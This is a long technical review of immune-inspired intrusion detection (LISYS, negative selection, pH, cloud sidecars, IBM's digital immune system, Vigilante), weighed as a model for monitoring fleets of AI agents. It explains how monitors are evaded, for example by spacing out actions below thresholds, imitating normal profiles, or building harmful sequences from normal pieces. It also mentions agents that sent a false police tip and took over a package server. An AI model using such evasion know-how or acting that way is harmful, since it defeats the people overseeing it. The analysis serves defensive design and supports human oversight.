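For the original test, Hofmeyr and Forrest recorded 2.3 million connections over 50 days on a network of 50 computers in their department. They removed traffic to web and file servers, which constantly communicate with new computers and so have no stable normal pattern. The remaining 1.5 million connections contained only 3,900 different strings. The attacks were seven real incidents from the same network. Most were probes for vulnerable services, but in at least one the intruder took over a computer.

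They then simulated LISYS with 100 detectors on each computer. After 30 days of normal traffic, the incidents arrived a day apart. LISYS detected all seven and flagged at least 44% of the abnormal strings in each. It also raised an average of 1.76 false alarms a day. Specialists at the time considered fewer than ten a day very low.

A simulated day had 25,000 connections, so there was about one false alarm for every 14,000 connections, which meets the target of 1 in 10,000 from the first section's example. Even so, most alarms in normal use would have been false. With seven incidents and about 88 false alarms in 50 days, roughly one alarm in 14 would be real, if each incident counts as one alarm. A department can manage two alarms a day, especially when the operator can ignore the false ones.

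False alarms rose sharply, to 15 a day, when Hofmeyr and Forrest shortened the training period from four days to half a day. The second signal reduced false alarms by a factor of three, and raising the activation threshold from one match to ten reduced them by nearly a factor of ten.

However, the simulated normal traffic was easier to handle than real traffic. Each connection was drawn at random from the recorded strings, so no new strings appeared. Random draws also spread the unusual but harmless connections evenly over time, which is the pattern that the activation threshold filters out best.

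Two later studies used new recordings. Balthrop, Forrest and Glickman, in *Revisiting LISYS*, tested a simplified version, without the second signal or memory, on two weeks of traffic from a network of six computers. They attacked the network with Nessus, a free security scanner. LISYS responded overwhelmingly to a full scan of the network's ports, but it detected only two of a group of five other attacks. It also detected nothing in the first half of a series that began with a stealthier scan. Part of the problem was that LISYS looked only at SYN packets. An informal survey that Balthrop and colleagues mention suggests that even a perfect detector with this limit could catch at most about 40% of the common kinds of attack.

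Glickman and colleagues tested the full system on 62 days of traffic from a network with 17 active machines, and kept the normal traffic in its original order. They raised the activation threshold to 100 matches and the training period to 20 days. Over 120 runs, LISYS flagged an average of 61.4% of attack packets and raised 4.1 false alarms a day. These results look only slightly worse than the original ones because this network was quieter. It carried about 6,700 packets a day, so there was one false alarm for every 1,600 or so, about nine times the original rate.

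Its success depended heavily on the attack:

| Attack | Attack packets | Runs in which LISYS flagged at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on the firewall | 12 | 1 of 120 |
| Search for outdated services | 27 | 99 of 120 |
| Probes of a remote-login service | 60 | 83 of 120 |
| Denial of service | 301 | 119 of 120 |
| Attack on a file server | 664 | 109 of 120 |

For comparison, Glickman and colleagues wrote a simple program that memorized the 860 different packets from the first 30 days and flagged everything else. It caught 97.7% of attack packets but raised 101.7 false alarms a day. After they added a second signal and approximate matching, it caught 80% to 98% of attack packets with about 20 false alarms a day. An operator who could handle 20 false alarms a day would do better with this program. LISYS is preferable only when the operator needs fewer than about ten. They also acknowledge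 that they adjusted LISYS's settings on the same data they used for the test, including the attacks, so it might do worse on a new network.

As the nearly invisible firewall attack illustrates, an attacker can stay below the activation threshold by making few connections, or by spacing them out so that the count falls between them. Hofmeyr and Forrest had conceded this weakness, but none of these tests included an attacker who tried to exploit it. A threshold that requires repetition is also unsuitable when a single action does the harm, as when Anthropic's model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

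### Small errors and no outside control

Hofmeyr and Forrest list the properties that make the immune system worth copying. Two of these would matter a great deal in a fleet of AI agents, and one is tolerance of errors. They write that "the effect of any single [immune system] action is small", so a few mistakes are not catastrophic.

This is true of a body that wrongly kills one cell among trillions, and of LISYS, which only sends alarms, but it would not be true of watchers that can stop an agent halfway through a database migration. The claim also holds only if mistakes are few. Autoimmune disease consists of many small attacks on the same healthy tissue, and watchers that share a flaw could do something similar to a fleet. Hofmeyr and Forrest suggest that a later version of LISYS could block suspicious computers automatically, but warn that an incorrect response could deny service to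 legitimate users.

The other property is autonomy. In the immune system, they write, "there is no way of imposing outside control" or even centralized control from within. They consider this a strength, and for security it partly is, because there are no controls for an intruder to seize.

However, it would be a serious defect for human oversight. If the watchers began shutting down healthy agents, nobody could stop them or correct what they treat as normal behavior. It would also be hard to find out what they had been looking for, as it already is in LISYS, because each computer has different random detectors and most are gone within weeks. Even the body is less independent than the claim suggests, since doctors can suppress an immune system with drugs.

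LISYS as built had outside control. An operator confirmed its alarms, and its administrators could change the settings or turn it off. But Hofmeyr and Forrest saw removing the operator as a goal for later work. That seems the wrong goal for AI agents. A fleet could distribute detection and still give people a well-protected way to overrule the watchers' responses. Attackers might target this central point, but it would not need to read every agent's records, so it could be much simpler than a central reviewer and easier to defend.

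### Kim and Bentley's scaling test

Random detectors were practical in LISYS partly because it described each connection briefly. In 2001 Kim and Bentley, in *An Evaluation of Negative Selection in an Artificial Immune System*, tested a fuller description. They objected that LISYS could not detect an intruder who misused an otherwise normal connection. Their records had 33 fields, including the connection's duration, its number of packets and any errors in how it opened. They divided the values of each field into ten ranges, so a record became a string of 33 digits.

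The number of detectors required depends on *p*, the probability that a random detector matches a random record. Let *l* be the number of fields, *m* the number of values per field and *r* the number of neighboring fields that must agree. Any particular run of *r* fields agrees with probability *m*<sup>−*r*</sup>, and a run can start in *l* − *r* + 1 places, so approximately

*p* = *m*<sup>−*r*</sup> × (*l* − *r* + 1)

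The paper prints a slightly different expression, with (*l* − *r*)(*m* − 1)/*m* + 1 in the parentheses, but the numbers in its table fit the simpler one.

Suppose the operator will accept missing a share *q* of abnormal records. All *N* detectors miss a given record with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>, which is close to e<sup>−*pN*</sup>. Setting this equal to *q* gives the number of detectors:

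*N* = −ln(*q*) / *p*

Many random candidates die in training. With *S* normal records, a candidate survives only if it matches none of them, which has probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*S*</sup>. The number of attempts is therefore

attempts = *N* / (1 − *p*)<sup>*S*</sup>

Kim and Bentley used the 192 records of one type of connection, from a recording of only 15 to 20 minutes. With 20% misses allowed, the formulas and the experiment compare as follows:

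| Fields that must agree (*r*) | Detectors needed | Attempts needed | Result in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 51 | about 22,000 | none reported |
| 4 | about 535 | about 955 | no valid detector in a day |
| 9 | about 64 million | about 64 million | one detector every 70 seconds or so |

When *r* is small, each detector matches many patterns, so a few are enough, but the system has to discard nearly all candidates because they match something normal. Most candidates survive with a large *r*, but each covers so little that the system needs an enormous number of them.

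The result for *r* = 4 is surprising because the formulas predict fewer than two attempts per valid detector. The formulas assume that each field takes its ten values equally often and independently of the other fields. Real traffic is probably much more uneven, so random detectors match normal records far more often than predicted.

Kim and Bentley generated 1,000 detectors with *r* = 9 in each of five runs, which took about 20 hours per run. On average, the detectors flagged 14% to 16% of the records from four simulated attacks, 12.6% of the normal records set aside for testing, and 2.3% of random strings. The false-positive rate is imprecise because there were only 38 normal test records, but the detectors flagged them almost as often as records from attacks.

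The paper estimates that detecting 80% of abnormal records would require 643,775,165 detectors, which would take about 1,429 years to generate on the same computer. It seems to have misplaced a decimal point, because the formula gives about 64 million detectors. Generating those would take about 143 years, which is still impractical.

The projection is also doubtful because, according to the formula, 1,000 detectors should catch about one random string in 40,000, but they caught roughly 900 times as many. The trend in the results is better evidence against the method. As the number of detectors increased from 100 to 1,000, detection of the four attacks rose only from about 10% to about 15%, while the false-positive rate rose from 7.9% to 12.6%. Kim and Bentley concluded that negative selection should only filter out bad detectors, while some other process produces good ones.

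Balthrop and colleagues replied that the test showed the failure of one representation, not of negative selection itself. They thought 16 minutes of traffic was too little to establish what is normal. They also criticized the jump from *r* = 4 to *r* = 9 because it makes each detector about 100,000 times narrower when each field has ten possible values. Stibor, Bayarou and Eckert later confirmed in *An Investigation of R-Chunk Detector Generation on Higher Alphabets* that more values per field reduce the number of detectors a program can generate.

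Kim, Bentley and colleagues (2008) replied in *Immune System Approaches to Intrusion Detection* that the original experiments had raised *r* gradually from 4 until a valid detector appeared in a reasonable time, and that the richer records needed ten values per field. But they accepted that the representation and the matching rule could be at fault. This leaves an operator with an uncomfortable choice. LISYS was fast but ignored most of what happened on the network, and Kim and Bentley's attempt to include more made random detectors impractical. An AI agent's actions would be even harder to reduce to a few short fields.

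### Stibor's critique and the faster algorithms

A broader criticism came in 2005, when Stibor, Timmis and Eckert argued in *On the Appropriateness of Negative Selection defined over Hamming Shape-Space* that computer scientists had copied negative selection too naively and that it was "not appropriate and not applicable" for detecting network intrusions. According to Kim and colleagues, the central difficulty found in this line of work is that detectors fit the data badly when *r* is small, because the number of holes grows exponentially as *r* shrinks. A designer therefore wants *r* close to the full length of the string, but the time needed to generate detectors grows exponentially with *r*.

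Another study, *Is Negative Selection Appropriate for Anomaly Detection?* (Stibor, Mohr and colleagues, 2005), questioned one of the method's main attractions, that it needs only examples of normal behavior. It found that a version using numbers instead of strings also needed examples of abnormal behavior to be accurate. One-class support vector machines, a standard statistical method, needed only the normal ones.

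The objection about computing time now has a good answer. Elberfeld and Textor, in *Efficient Algorithms for String-Based Negative Selection*, showed that a program can build a compressed description of all the valid detectors in polynomial time, without generating them one by one. In *Negative selection algorithms on strings with efficient training and linear-time classification*, they also made checking a new string fast.

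The idea is easiest to understand with a simpler type of detector, the *r-chunk*, which specifies *r* neighboring values at one position and ignores the rest of the string. Any chunk that never occurs in a normal record is a valid detector, so a program can store the chunks that do occur and treat all others as detectors. With Kim and Bentley's 192 records and *r* = 9, the program would store at most 4,800 of the 25 billion possible chunks.

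The faster algorithms also allowed a fairer comparison with other methods. Textor (2012), in *A comparative study of negative selection based anomaly detection in sequence data*, tested them on 14 real-world data sets. On average, negative selection did slightly better than the competing methods, including those based on kernels and on the frequencies of short sequences. The belief that negative selection cannot compete was probably too pessimistic, at least for naturally sequential data.

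One version of negative selection scores a string by counting the detectors that match it, and raises an alarm if the score reaches a threshold the user chooses. Textor notes in *Negative Selection Algorithms* that this version may be too slow for large files and large alphabets. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but also misses more attacks. A complete set of detectors responds to every chunk that was not in the training data, including harmless ones.

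The compressed version also loses some of what made LISYS suitable for a network without a center. If every computer holds the complete set for the same normal data, they all have the same holes, and the network loses the random turnover that kept moving the gaps. An operator could restore some diversity by rearranging the fields differently on each computer, but that brings back the scattered holes that Stibor and colleagues described.

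No algorithm, however fast, can detect an attack made entirely of normal pieces. The string 1001 was a hole because each of its three-bit parts also occurred in a normal string. An attacker who knows what normal behavior looks like can build such a sequence deliberately. An AI agent might produce one unintentionally if every short run of steps in a harmful task looks like ordinary work.

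## pH and cloud sidecars: automatic response on each machine

LISYS used random detectors partly because a list of normal behavior is awkward to split across a network. A single computer can hold the whole list, and some of the same researchers used this simpler approach to protect individual programs. By 2000 they had a version that responded to its own alarms automatically.

### A profile of system calls

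A program must ask the operating system to open a file, use the network or start another program, and each request is a *system call*. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) reasoned that a program does damage only through these calls. They proposed learning the short sequences of calls that a program normally makes and flagging any new sequence.

In their small example, a normal run makes eight calls: open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close. What each call does is irrelevant to the method. A window of four calls slides along the run, and for each call the monitor records which calls come one, two and three places later:

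| Call | One place later | Two places later | Three places later |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | read, getrlimit | mmap | mmap, close |
| read | mmap | mmap | open |
| mmap | mmap, open, close | open, getrlimit | getrlimit, mmap |
| getrlimit | mmap | close | |

Suppose a later run has "open" in fourth place instead of "mmap". Four of the run's pairs are not in the table. The new "open" comes three places after the first "open" and two places after "read", and it comes one place before another "open" and two places before "getrlimit". This one changed call therefore produces mismatches in 4 of the run's 18 pairs, or 22%.

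Real profiles were small. When the researchers sent 112 varied test messages through sendmail, a mail program, it made more than 1.5 million system calls, but the resulting profile had only about 1,500 pairs. With a window of six, roughly 5% to 32% of the sequences from other common programs were abnormal when compared with this profile.

The method ignores the details of each call, such as which file the program opens. That makes it fast, but it misses a program that opens the wrong file while making its calls in the usual order.

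### How pH slows a program down

The 1996 version analyzed recordings after the fact. In *Automated Response Using System-Call Delays*, Somayaji and Forrest (2000) built the method into the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and added an automatic response. They called the system pH, short for process homeostasis, after the small, continual corrections that keep a body's internal state steady. pH checks every system call on the computer before the kernel carries it out. The slowdown was small enough for daily use. Compiling the Linux kernel, a long job, took about 4% longer.

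When pH finds unusual calls, it makes the program wait. Let *n* be the number of unusual calls among the program's last 128. In the version that Somayaji (2002), in *Operating System Stability and Security through Process Homeostasis*, tested most fully, whenever *n* is above zero the delay is

delay per call = 0.01 × 2<sup>*n*</sup> seconds

The delay also applies to normal calls until the unusual ones drop out of the last 128. If the unusual calls come one right after another and the program keeps running, the rule gives these totals:

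| Unusual calls in a row | Longest delay per call | Total delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| 5 | 0.32 seconds | 40 seconds |
| 10 | 10 seconds | 21 minutes |
| 15 | 5.5 minutes | 10.6 hours |

The rule doubles the delay each time because the intrusions Somayaji and Forrest studied produced unusual calls in tight clusters, while harmless new behavior more often produces only one or two unusual calls. Long delays can stop an attack because network connections time out.

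But some attacks need only one unusual call, which makes a program start a command shell for the intruder. pH would then compare the shell's behavior with the shell's own profile, and it might look normal. So pH has a special rule for calls that start another program, which applies if *n* has ever reached a set threshold. The first version refused the call, and later versions suspend the program for two days. Somayaji made the change because a refusal can alter what a healthy program does next, whereas a suspended program usually carries on from where it stopped once a person releases it.

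pH also keeps learning. After 30 unusual calls in total, it stops enforcing a program's profile and learns a new one. If *n* exceeds 12, however, it discards what it has recently learned, so that a burst of strange behavior does not become part of the new normal.

### What pH stopped

Somayaji's dissertation lists nine attacks. With both responses switched on, pH stopped eight of them. Somayaji inferred two of the nine outcomes, including one of the eight successes, from recorded calls.

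Delays alone stopped only two of the eight attacks, including one through sendmail that pH held up for hours. The other six required the two-day suspension, the least graded part of the design, with its threshold set to a single unusual call.

The attack that got through exploited an old printing program. It ran the program 1,001 times and produced 2,009 unusual calls, but only a few in each run. pH would have slowed the first several runs by a few seconds each and then, after 30 unusual calls, treated the behavior as normal. LISYS had the same weakness, though activity had to persist for days before LISYS treated it as normal.

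Two of the successes also involved attacks on the program that handles remote logins, whose profile the researchers had built by deliberately exercising it. pH might not have had that profile in practice. During three weeks on Somayaji's home computer, it never observed enough of the program's behavior to finish a profile, so it could not have protected the program directly.

### False alarms on four working machines

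Somayaji ran pH on four computers in ordinary use. An intervention here means that a person told pH to accept a program's behavior:

| Computer | Days on which pH could respond | Unusual calls per day | Interventions per day | Programs with a finished profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somayaji's home computer | 20 | 53 | 2.45 | 161 of 528 |
| One person's office computer | 18 | 31 | 0.45 | 72 of 279 |
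| University mail and web server | 66 | 22 | 0.61 | 105 of 823 |
| School web server | 75 | 6 | 0.20 | 62 of 213 |

pH had not yet responded to a real attack outside the laboratory, so these were false alarms. (On the university server, 16 of the 40 interventions were an administrator's mistakes.) The school's server did best because it did the same few things every day.

The home computer's results look much better per system call than per day. Its programs made 5.8 billion system calls in 22 days, and pH flagged 1,061 of them, or about one in 5.4 million, although the total includes calls by programs that pH was not yet judging. Somayaji still had to intervene more than twice a day. At the rates in the table, 10,000 such machines would need between 2,000 and 24,500 interventions a day.

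These tests also used a milder setting than the one that stopped most of the attacks. The threshold for suspending a program was ten unusual calls instead of one, so suspensions almost never happened. Somayaji later used the strict setting at home for several months, with interruptions. In the last two weeks of that trial, Somayaji had to intervene about 1.2 times a day, not counting deliberate experiments, but only 80 of 1,467 programs had a finished profile by then.

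Coverage was poor on every machine. Small scheduled programs quickly developed stable profiles, but complicated ones such as web browsers did not during the three-week test. A general-purpose AI agent is much more like a browser, so the method would better suit a service with a narrow job, such as the package server that OpenAI's agents took over.

### When a delay does harm

The total harm from false alarms is their number multiplied by the average harm each one does. Base rates make it hard to reduce the number enough, so pH reduces the harm from each. Weak evidence delays the program by a couple of seconds, and only strong evidence delays it for hours. A person who disagrees can cancel the delay, usually with nothing lost. If an automatic defense has to act on doubtful alarms, this is a sensible way to limit autoimmune failure.

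Delaying a program works less well when other programs depend on it. Somayaji and Forrest found that delays to a clock or a battery monitor were a nuisance, but delays to the program that controls the display could freeze a user's whole session. On the home computer, part of the nightly backup system reached 20 recent unusual calls, at which point the rule makes each call wait nearly three hours. The backup runs at 2:15 in the morning, when nobody is watching who can release it. Delaying an AI agent that holds a lock on a database would cause similar trouble, because every other agent that needs the data would have to wait too.

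The worst case came from routine maintenance. In December 2001 Somayaji bought a printer whose software required a new version of the C library, a collection of code that nearly every program on the machine shared. Almost every program then behaved abnormally, and Somayaji had to restart the computer in a special mode and tell pH to accept the new behavior. An operator who updates the model behind a fleet could cause the same problem in thousands of agents at once. The operator could suspend the watchers and relearn the profiles after each planned update, but that would leave the fleet unprotected just when its behavior is least familiar.

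Like LISYS's activation threshold, a brief delay does not help against an act that does its harm in one step, such as the false police tip. A delay is also of little use unless someone uses the time to investigate. Somayaji and Forrest considered ending any program that had been delayed for 30 minutes or more, but this would make the response irreversible in exactly the cases nobody had investigated.

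Slowing activity down has had some success elsewhere. *The Evolution of System-call Monitoring* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji, 2008) describes a method that slows the spread of malicious software by limiting how fast a computer can open new network connections. Hewlett-Packard built this method into a product. But the paper lists graded response among the principles that remain controversial in computer security.

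### Intruders who imitate normal behavior

The attacks used to test pH were not designed to evade a system-call monitor. In 2002 Wagner and Soto showed that an intruder who knows about the monitor can escape detection by imitating a program's normal behavior. Their result prompted years of work on both attacks and defenses, which the 2008 retrospective reviews. The method's inventors wrote that retrospective, so they have a stake in the method, but they concede a good deal.

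Many defenders responded by recording more about each call. Tandon and Chan added the details a program passes with its calls, such as file names. Their system detected more attacks but ran 4 to 10 times more slowly. Sekar and colleagues recorded where in the program's code each call came from, which improved detection, reduced false alarms and shortened the learning period by a factor of about ten. Others derived the permitted behavior from the program's code instead of from examples. This eliminates false alarms and leaves no learning period for an attacker to corrupt, but it permits everything in the code, including rarely used features that intruders like to exploit.

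All this clearly helped against ordinary attacks, but it helped less against adaptive ones because researchers developing attacks automated the search for imitations. Forrest and colleagues conclude that an attacker who can corrupt a program's memory can evade virtually any monitor of this kind if the monitor is the only defense. They leave open how practical such evasion is on computers that also protect their memory.

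Secrecy was another possible defense, since an imitator needs to know what the monitor accepts. The first version of pH stored its profiles where any user of the machine could read them, a flaw that is easy to fix. In 2002 Somayaji judged that hiding from pH would be difficult in practice even for an attacker who had the exact profile. The automated methods of the next few years make that judgment look too optimistic.

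Hiding a profile does little good if an attacker can reconstruct it by running the same program in the same way, so secrecy depends on profiles differing between machines. LISYS made them differ by having each computer rearrange its data at random, whereas system-call profiles differ because people use their computers differently. For one printing program, only 29% of the sequences in a profile from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also appeared in one from the University of New Mexico. Somayaji found much less variety among three machines running the same version of Linux. When he compared two machines' profiles of the same program, on average 73% to 79% of the system-call pairs found in either profile appeared in both.

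That overlap gives an imitator plenty of common behavior to copy. Forrest and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had thoroughly investigated how far diversity defeats imitation in practice. A fleet would probably have less diversity than these machines did, because its agents are often copies of one model with similar instructions. A misbehaving agent also has an advantage over an outside intruder, because the profile describes the agent's own ordinary work.

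The commercial version of the method, Primary Response from Sana Security, combined the profile with other defenses. One layer prevented intruders from inserting their own code into a program, which is how most imitation attacks begin. Another blocked unusual calls that affected files and checked the details of those calls. The designers chose blocking over delaying because they judged that most programs cope better with a failed file operation than with other failures. The retrospective gives no test results for the product, but the combination directly addresses the weakness to imitation, because an intruder must first defeat a separate defense.

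### Sidecars in the cloud

Cloud services usually run programs in *containers*, which package a program with the files it needs. Kubernetes is a widely used system for managing containers. In Kubernetes, a *sidecar* is a second container that runs beside an application to add a function such as security (*Self-Healing by design*, 2026). Security sidecars are a modern counterpart of pH, with a separate sidecar monitoring each application.

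Automatic response on each machine would be a change from common practice. According to *Evaluating autonomous self-healing against persistent cyber-attacks* (2026), central security teams have traditionally protected cloud systems, often with tools that only react to attacks. Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent*, argues for putting a defender on the machine itself because there are too few human experts to watch everything, and because malicious software may block or fake the messages a machine sends to a remote monitoring center. Kott also warns that such a defender could harm a friendly computer, a risk the operator has to weigh against the losses from doing nothing.

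*This AI Research Proposes an AI Agent Immune System for Adaptive Cybersecurity* (Razzaq, September 2025) reports on a design from researchers at Google and the University of Arkansas at Little Rock. A small AI agent runs beside each cloud workload and learns the workload's normal pattern of system calls, requests and connections. When something unusual happens, the agent combines its own score with information from other agents to estimate the risk. If the risk exceeds a threshold, the agent acts without central approval. It can isolate the container, replace login credentials, limit the rate of requests or tighten access rules.

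*AI-Driven Cybersecurity* (2025), another summary of the research, describes the test. It was a 72-hour simulation in which the researchers injected misuse of software interfaces and attempts to spread from one workload to others. They compared the sidecars with two centralized systems:

| System | Share of alarms that were real | Detection rate | Time from decision to response |
|---|---|---|---|
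| Fixed rules | 71% | 58% | about 750 milliseconds |
| Central classifier, trained in batches | 83% | 76% | about 540 milliseconds |
| Sidecar agents | 91% | 87% | about 220 milliseconds |

The sidecars used less than 10% of the host machines' processor time and memory. The headline claim that they respond 3.4 times faster is relative to the fixed rules. They were about 2.5 times faster than the better central system, a difference of a third of a second.

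That saving is tiny beside the delays in the incidents of 2026, when people took days or months to notice what agents had done. Both central systems in the test would also have avoided those delays, because they acted automatically. Nearly all of the gain in speed comes from removing the human from the response, and moving the watcher next to the workload adds little. A response after 220 milliseconds may still come too late to stop a single destructive command. pH gave a stronger guarantee than a fast reaction because it judged each call before it took effect.

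The sidecars may have been more accurate because they saw more local detail, or because the researchers gave them a better detection method, which a central monitor could also use. Neither account of the test gives a false-positive rate or mentions an attacker who changed tactics in response to the sidecars.

It is possible to work out what the false-positive rate must have been for any given share of harmful events in the test. With 91% of alarms real and 87% of harmful events detected, there were about 0.086 false alarms for every harmful event. The last column shows how the same detector would do in a fleet where one event in 10,000 is harmful:

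| Share of test events that were harmful | Implied false-positive rate | Share of alarms that would be real in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.6% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 0.09% | 9% |

Even in the most favorable of these cases, ten out of eleven alarms in the fleet would be false, so the choice of response matters. A rate limit on requests resembles pH's delays, and an operator can lift it with little loss. Replacing a credential is more drastic because it locks out everything else that still uses the old one. Many of the agents in OpenAI's July test shared a login, so a sidecar that replaced it after one false alarm would have cut them all off.

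## Sharing alerts and cures: IBM's digital immune system, Vigilante and faulty updates

pH protected each computer separately, so an attack that it stopped on one machine could still surprise the next. A fleet would gain a great deal if one watcher's discovery could protect all the other agents, but one watcher's mistake could then reach all of them too. Two research groups designed very different ways to spread a defense. In IBM's digital immune system, machines sent suspicious files to a center that worked out a cure. In Vigilante, from the University of Cambridge and Microsoft Research, machines warned one another directly.

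### IBM's case against a center

In *A Biologically Inspired Immune System for Computers*, Kephart argued in 1994 that anti-virus companies would soon fall hopelessly behind. Two or three new viruses appeared every day, and an expert sometimes needed hours or days to analyze one. Companies typically sent updates once a month, but the Internet worm of 1988 had reached hundreds or perhaps thousands of machines in less than a day. Kephart wrote that humans could not have survived as a species if they had relied on a central agency to defend them against every disease.

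Speed matters because epidemics have a threshold. If each infected computer infects 0.9 others on average before someone cleans it, an outbreak that starts with one machine reaches about ten in total and dies out. If each infects 1.1 others, the outbreak can keep growing. A defense can therefore stop an outbreak without preventing every infection, as long as it ends infections quickly enough to keep that average below one.

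Kephart also doubted that the distinction between self and nonself was enough for software. The body's chemistry is stable, and rejecting a harmless foreign substance rarely hurts it. Computer users often install new programs, and a false alarm can lead them to delete a good program or stop using anti-virus software. Kephart concluded that a false alarm may do much more harm than the virus. The body can also safely kill an infected cell because it has plenty of others, but a user may have only one copy of a program, so IBM preferred to repair infected programs. AI agents fall between these two cases, since an operator can easily start another copy of an agent but may not be able to recover its half-finished work.

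### From a suspicious file to a tested cure

Despite this argument, IBM centralized the analysis. Kephart, Sorkin and colleagues (1997), in *Blueprint for a computer immune system*, give three reasons. The analysis needed a lot of processing power and memory, it was easier to develop for one type of machine, and it required a collection of infected files, which would have been a security risk on customers' computers. They thought decentralizing the analysis might eventually be worthwhile, partly because different computers could then use different signatures for the same virus.

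Detection stayed on the customer's machine, and its best method was unusually precise. When it was installed, IBM's software stored a fingerprint of each program. The fingerprint was less than 100 bytes long and included the program's size and several checksums (short numbers computed from its contents). If a program later changed, the software tried to rebuild the original from the new version. A successful rebuild was strong evidence of a virus, because rebuilding usually works after an infection but not after an ordinary update. To avoid notice, a virus has to leave its host program working, while an update discards too much of the old program for it to be rebuilt.

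In laboratory tests, this method caught more than 99% of infections by viruses that did not overwrite their hosts. IBM had used it in its product since 1994, and Kephart and colleagues knew of no confirmed false alarms. LISYS and pH raised false alarms because they treated unfamiliar behavior as suspect, whereas this method looked for something viruses do that healthy updates almost never do. It could not help with a program that was already infected when the software first examined it. For those programs, IBM had a statistical classifier. It caught about 85% of unfamiliar viruses in early tests, but the researchers had not yet finished checking it for false alarms.

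When a machine found a suspicious file, it encrypted a sample and sent it to the customer's administrator, who could remove confidential material or let the system forward samples automatically. The center first checked whether it already knew the virus. If not, it ran the sample in a sealed-off environment with decoy programs, which it opened, copied and ran so that the virus would infect them. It then compared the decoys before and after infection to find which parts of the virus stayed the same and how the virus attached itself to a program.

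The center then chose a signature, a short string of bytes that occurs in every copy of the virus and almost never elsewhere. It took candidates of 16 to 24 bytes from the virus's code, used a collection of about 20,000 uninfected programs to estimate how likely each candidate was to turn up in an ordinary program, and picked the least likely. Like negative selection, this procedure rejects detectors that match self, but it starts from a captured virus instead of random strings.

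Before release, the signature had to match every sample of the virus and nothing in the collection of uninfected programs. The repair procedure had to restore each infected decoy to a working equivalent of the original. The customer's software then confirmed the exact identity of the virus before it repaired anything. Kephart and colleagues had found that a competing product botched 10% of its repairs.

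The prototype produced a tested cure for most viruses less than two minutes after receiving a sample, and took about five minutes for viruses in documents. The researchers estimated that an administrator could update 1,000 computers in under half an hour and that customers elsewhere could have the cure within hours. These are the developers' figures for a prototype and a planned service. As the product neared release, ESJ's *IBM, Symantec Team Automates Anti-Virus Efforts* (1999) reported a more cautious goal of sending out cures within hours and eventually minutes.

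Bussa's *The Future of Fighting Viruses* describes the commercial version. The security company Symantec licensed the technology in 1999 and began selling it in 2000. Computers called *gateways* sat between the customers and the center and compared each sample with files the center had already examined. Without them, thousands of reports of one virus could have swamped the center during an outbreak. Human analysts took over when the automatic analysis failed. Bussa recommended several analysis centers, because a single center was an obvious target for attackers and would leave customers without new cures if it went down.

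This is a compromise between central review and distributed detection. Local watchers flag files that look suspicious, the center receives only those files, and every customer benefits from what one customer found. But every customer also has to trust the center. A digital signature proves where an update came from, but it doesn't protect customers if the center has made a mistake.

### Alerts that carry their own proof

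Even two minutes is too long for some threats. A *worm* spreads across a network without anyone having to open a file. The Slammer worm of 2003 attacked Microsoft's SQL Server database software, and the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, ten infected machines would become more than 160,000 in two minutes, about twice the 75,000 that Slammer actually infected.

Direct warnings between machines are faster, but the receiver has to decide whether to believe them. One way is to check where a warning came from. In *Security in an autonomic computing environment* (2003), Chess, Palmer and White wrote that a system relying on another's information should ideally see the whole chain of systems that produced it. They noted that another organization may refuse to reveal the chain.

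*Vigilante* (Costa, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2005) avoided the problem by letting the receiver test each warning, called a *self-certifying alert*. The alert names the vulnerable program and the type of flaw, and contains the messages that exploited it. It also gives the position in those messages where the attacker placed the critical value, such as the address of the code to run next. The alert for the Slammer worm was only 457 bytes long.

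A few machines act as detectors. Each runs a copy of a program, modified to track data arriving from the network and raise an alarm if that data is about to take control. The tracking slows the program down, but a detector can run it purely as bait, so no real work is delayed. The tracking also sometimes raises false alarms. The detector removes these by putting each alert through the same check that the receivers will use before sending it.

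The receiving machine checks an alert by running a copy of the vulnerable program in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that it can throw away afterward. For a flaw like Slammer's, it replaces the attacker's address in the alert's messages with the address of a harmless function called Verified, then sends the messages to the program. If Verified runs, this shows that an outsider can make the program run code of their choice. If Verified does not run within a time limit, the machine discards the alert.

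The machine then replays the attack to find which conditions a message must meet to exploit the flaw, and builds a filter that blocks such messages. It suspends the vulnerable program while it builds the filter, which takes between a fraction of a second and a few seconds. Costa and colleagues measured each step for three real worms:

| Worm | Producing the alert | Checking the alert | Building the filter |
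|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 18 milliseconds | 10 milliseconds | 24 milliseconds |
| Blaster | 206 milliseconds | 18 milliseconds | 273 milliseconds |
| CodeRed | 2.7 seconds | 75 milliseconds | 3.4 seconds |

A successful check proves that the program on that machine has the flaw, so in that sense the check has no false positives. It doesn't prove that a worm is spreading, but blocking attacks on a real flaw is useful even without a worm. The check can miss real flaws, for example when the program converts the attacker's value into another form before using it, or when the attack depends on exact timing.

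Each machine checks messages against two filters. The narrow filter blocks only messages that would certainly exploit the flaw, so a slightly altered worm might get past it. The broad filter catches more variants but could also match harmless messages. When a message matches only the broad filter, the machine sends it to the slow detector and blocks it only if the detector confirms the attack. In the tests, the filters and the code that applied them used at most about 2% of processor time.

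### Who has to be trusted, and how many must detect

A machine that receives an alert has to trust only its own checking software, the virtual machine that contains the attack, and the program that builds the filter. All three are on the receiver's own computer. It does not have to trust the detector, the sender or any machine that passed the alert on. This list of trusted components is much shorter than in IBM's system.

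Delivering the alerts requires some central arrangements. A certification authority gives each machine a random identity, so that an attacker can't join the network many times under different names. Costa and colleagues also prefer to send alerts through *super-peers*, well-connected machines that run no vulnerable software outside a virtual machine. Super-peers hide the addresses of ordinary machines from a worm that could otherwise use the alert network to find victims, but are themselves more attractive targets than ordinary machines. Every alert also contains a working attack, which dishonest members receive along with everyone else.

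Costa and colleagues simulated a network of 500,000 machines, 1,000 of them super-peers. They set the number of susceptible machines to match each of the three worms and started each outbreak with ten infected machines. When one susceptible machine in 1,000 was a detector, the worm infected less than 5% of the susceptible machines. For Slammer, that ratio meant about 75 detectors among 75,000 susceptible machines.

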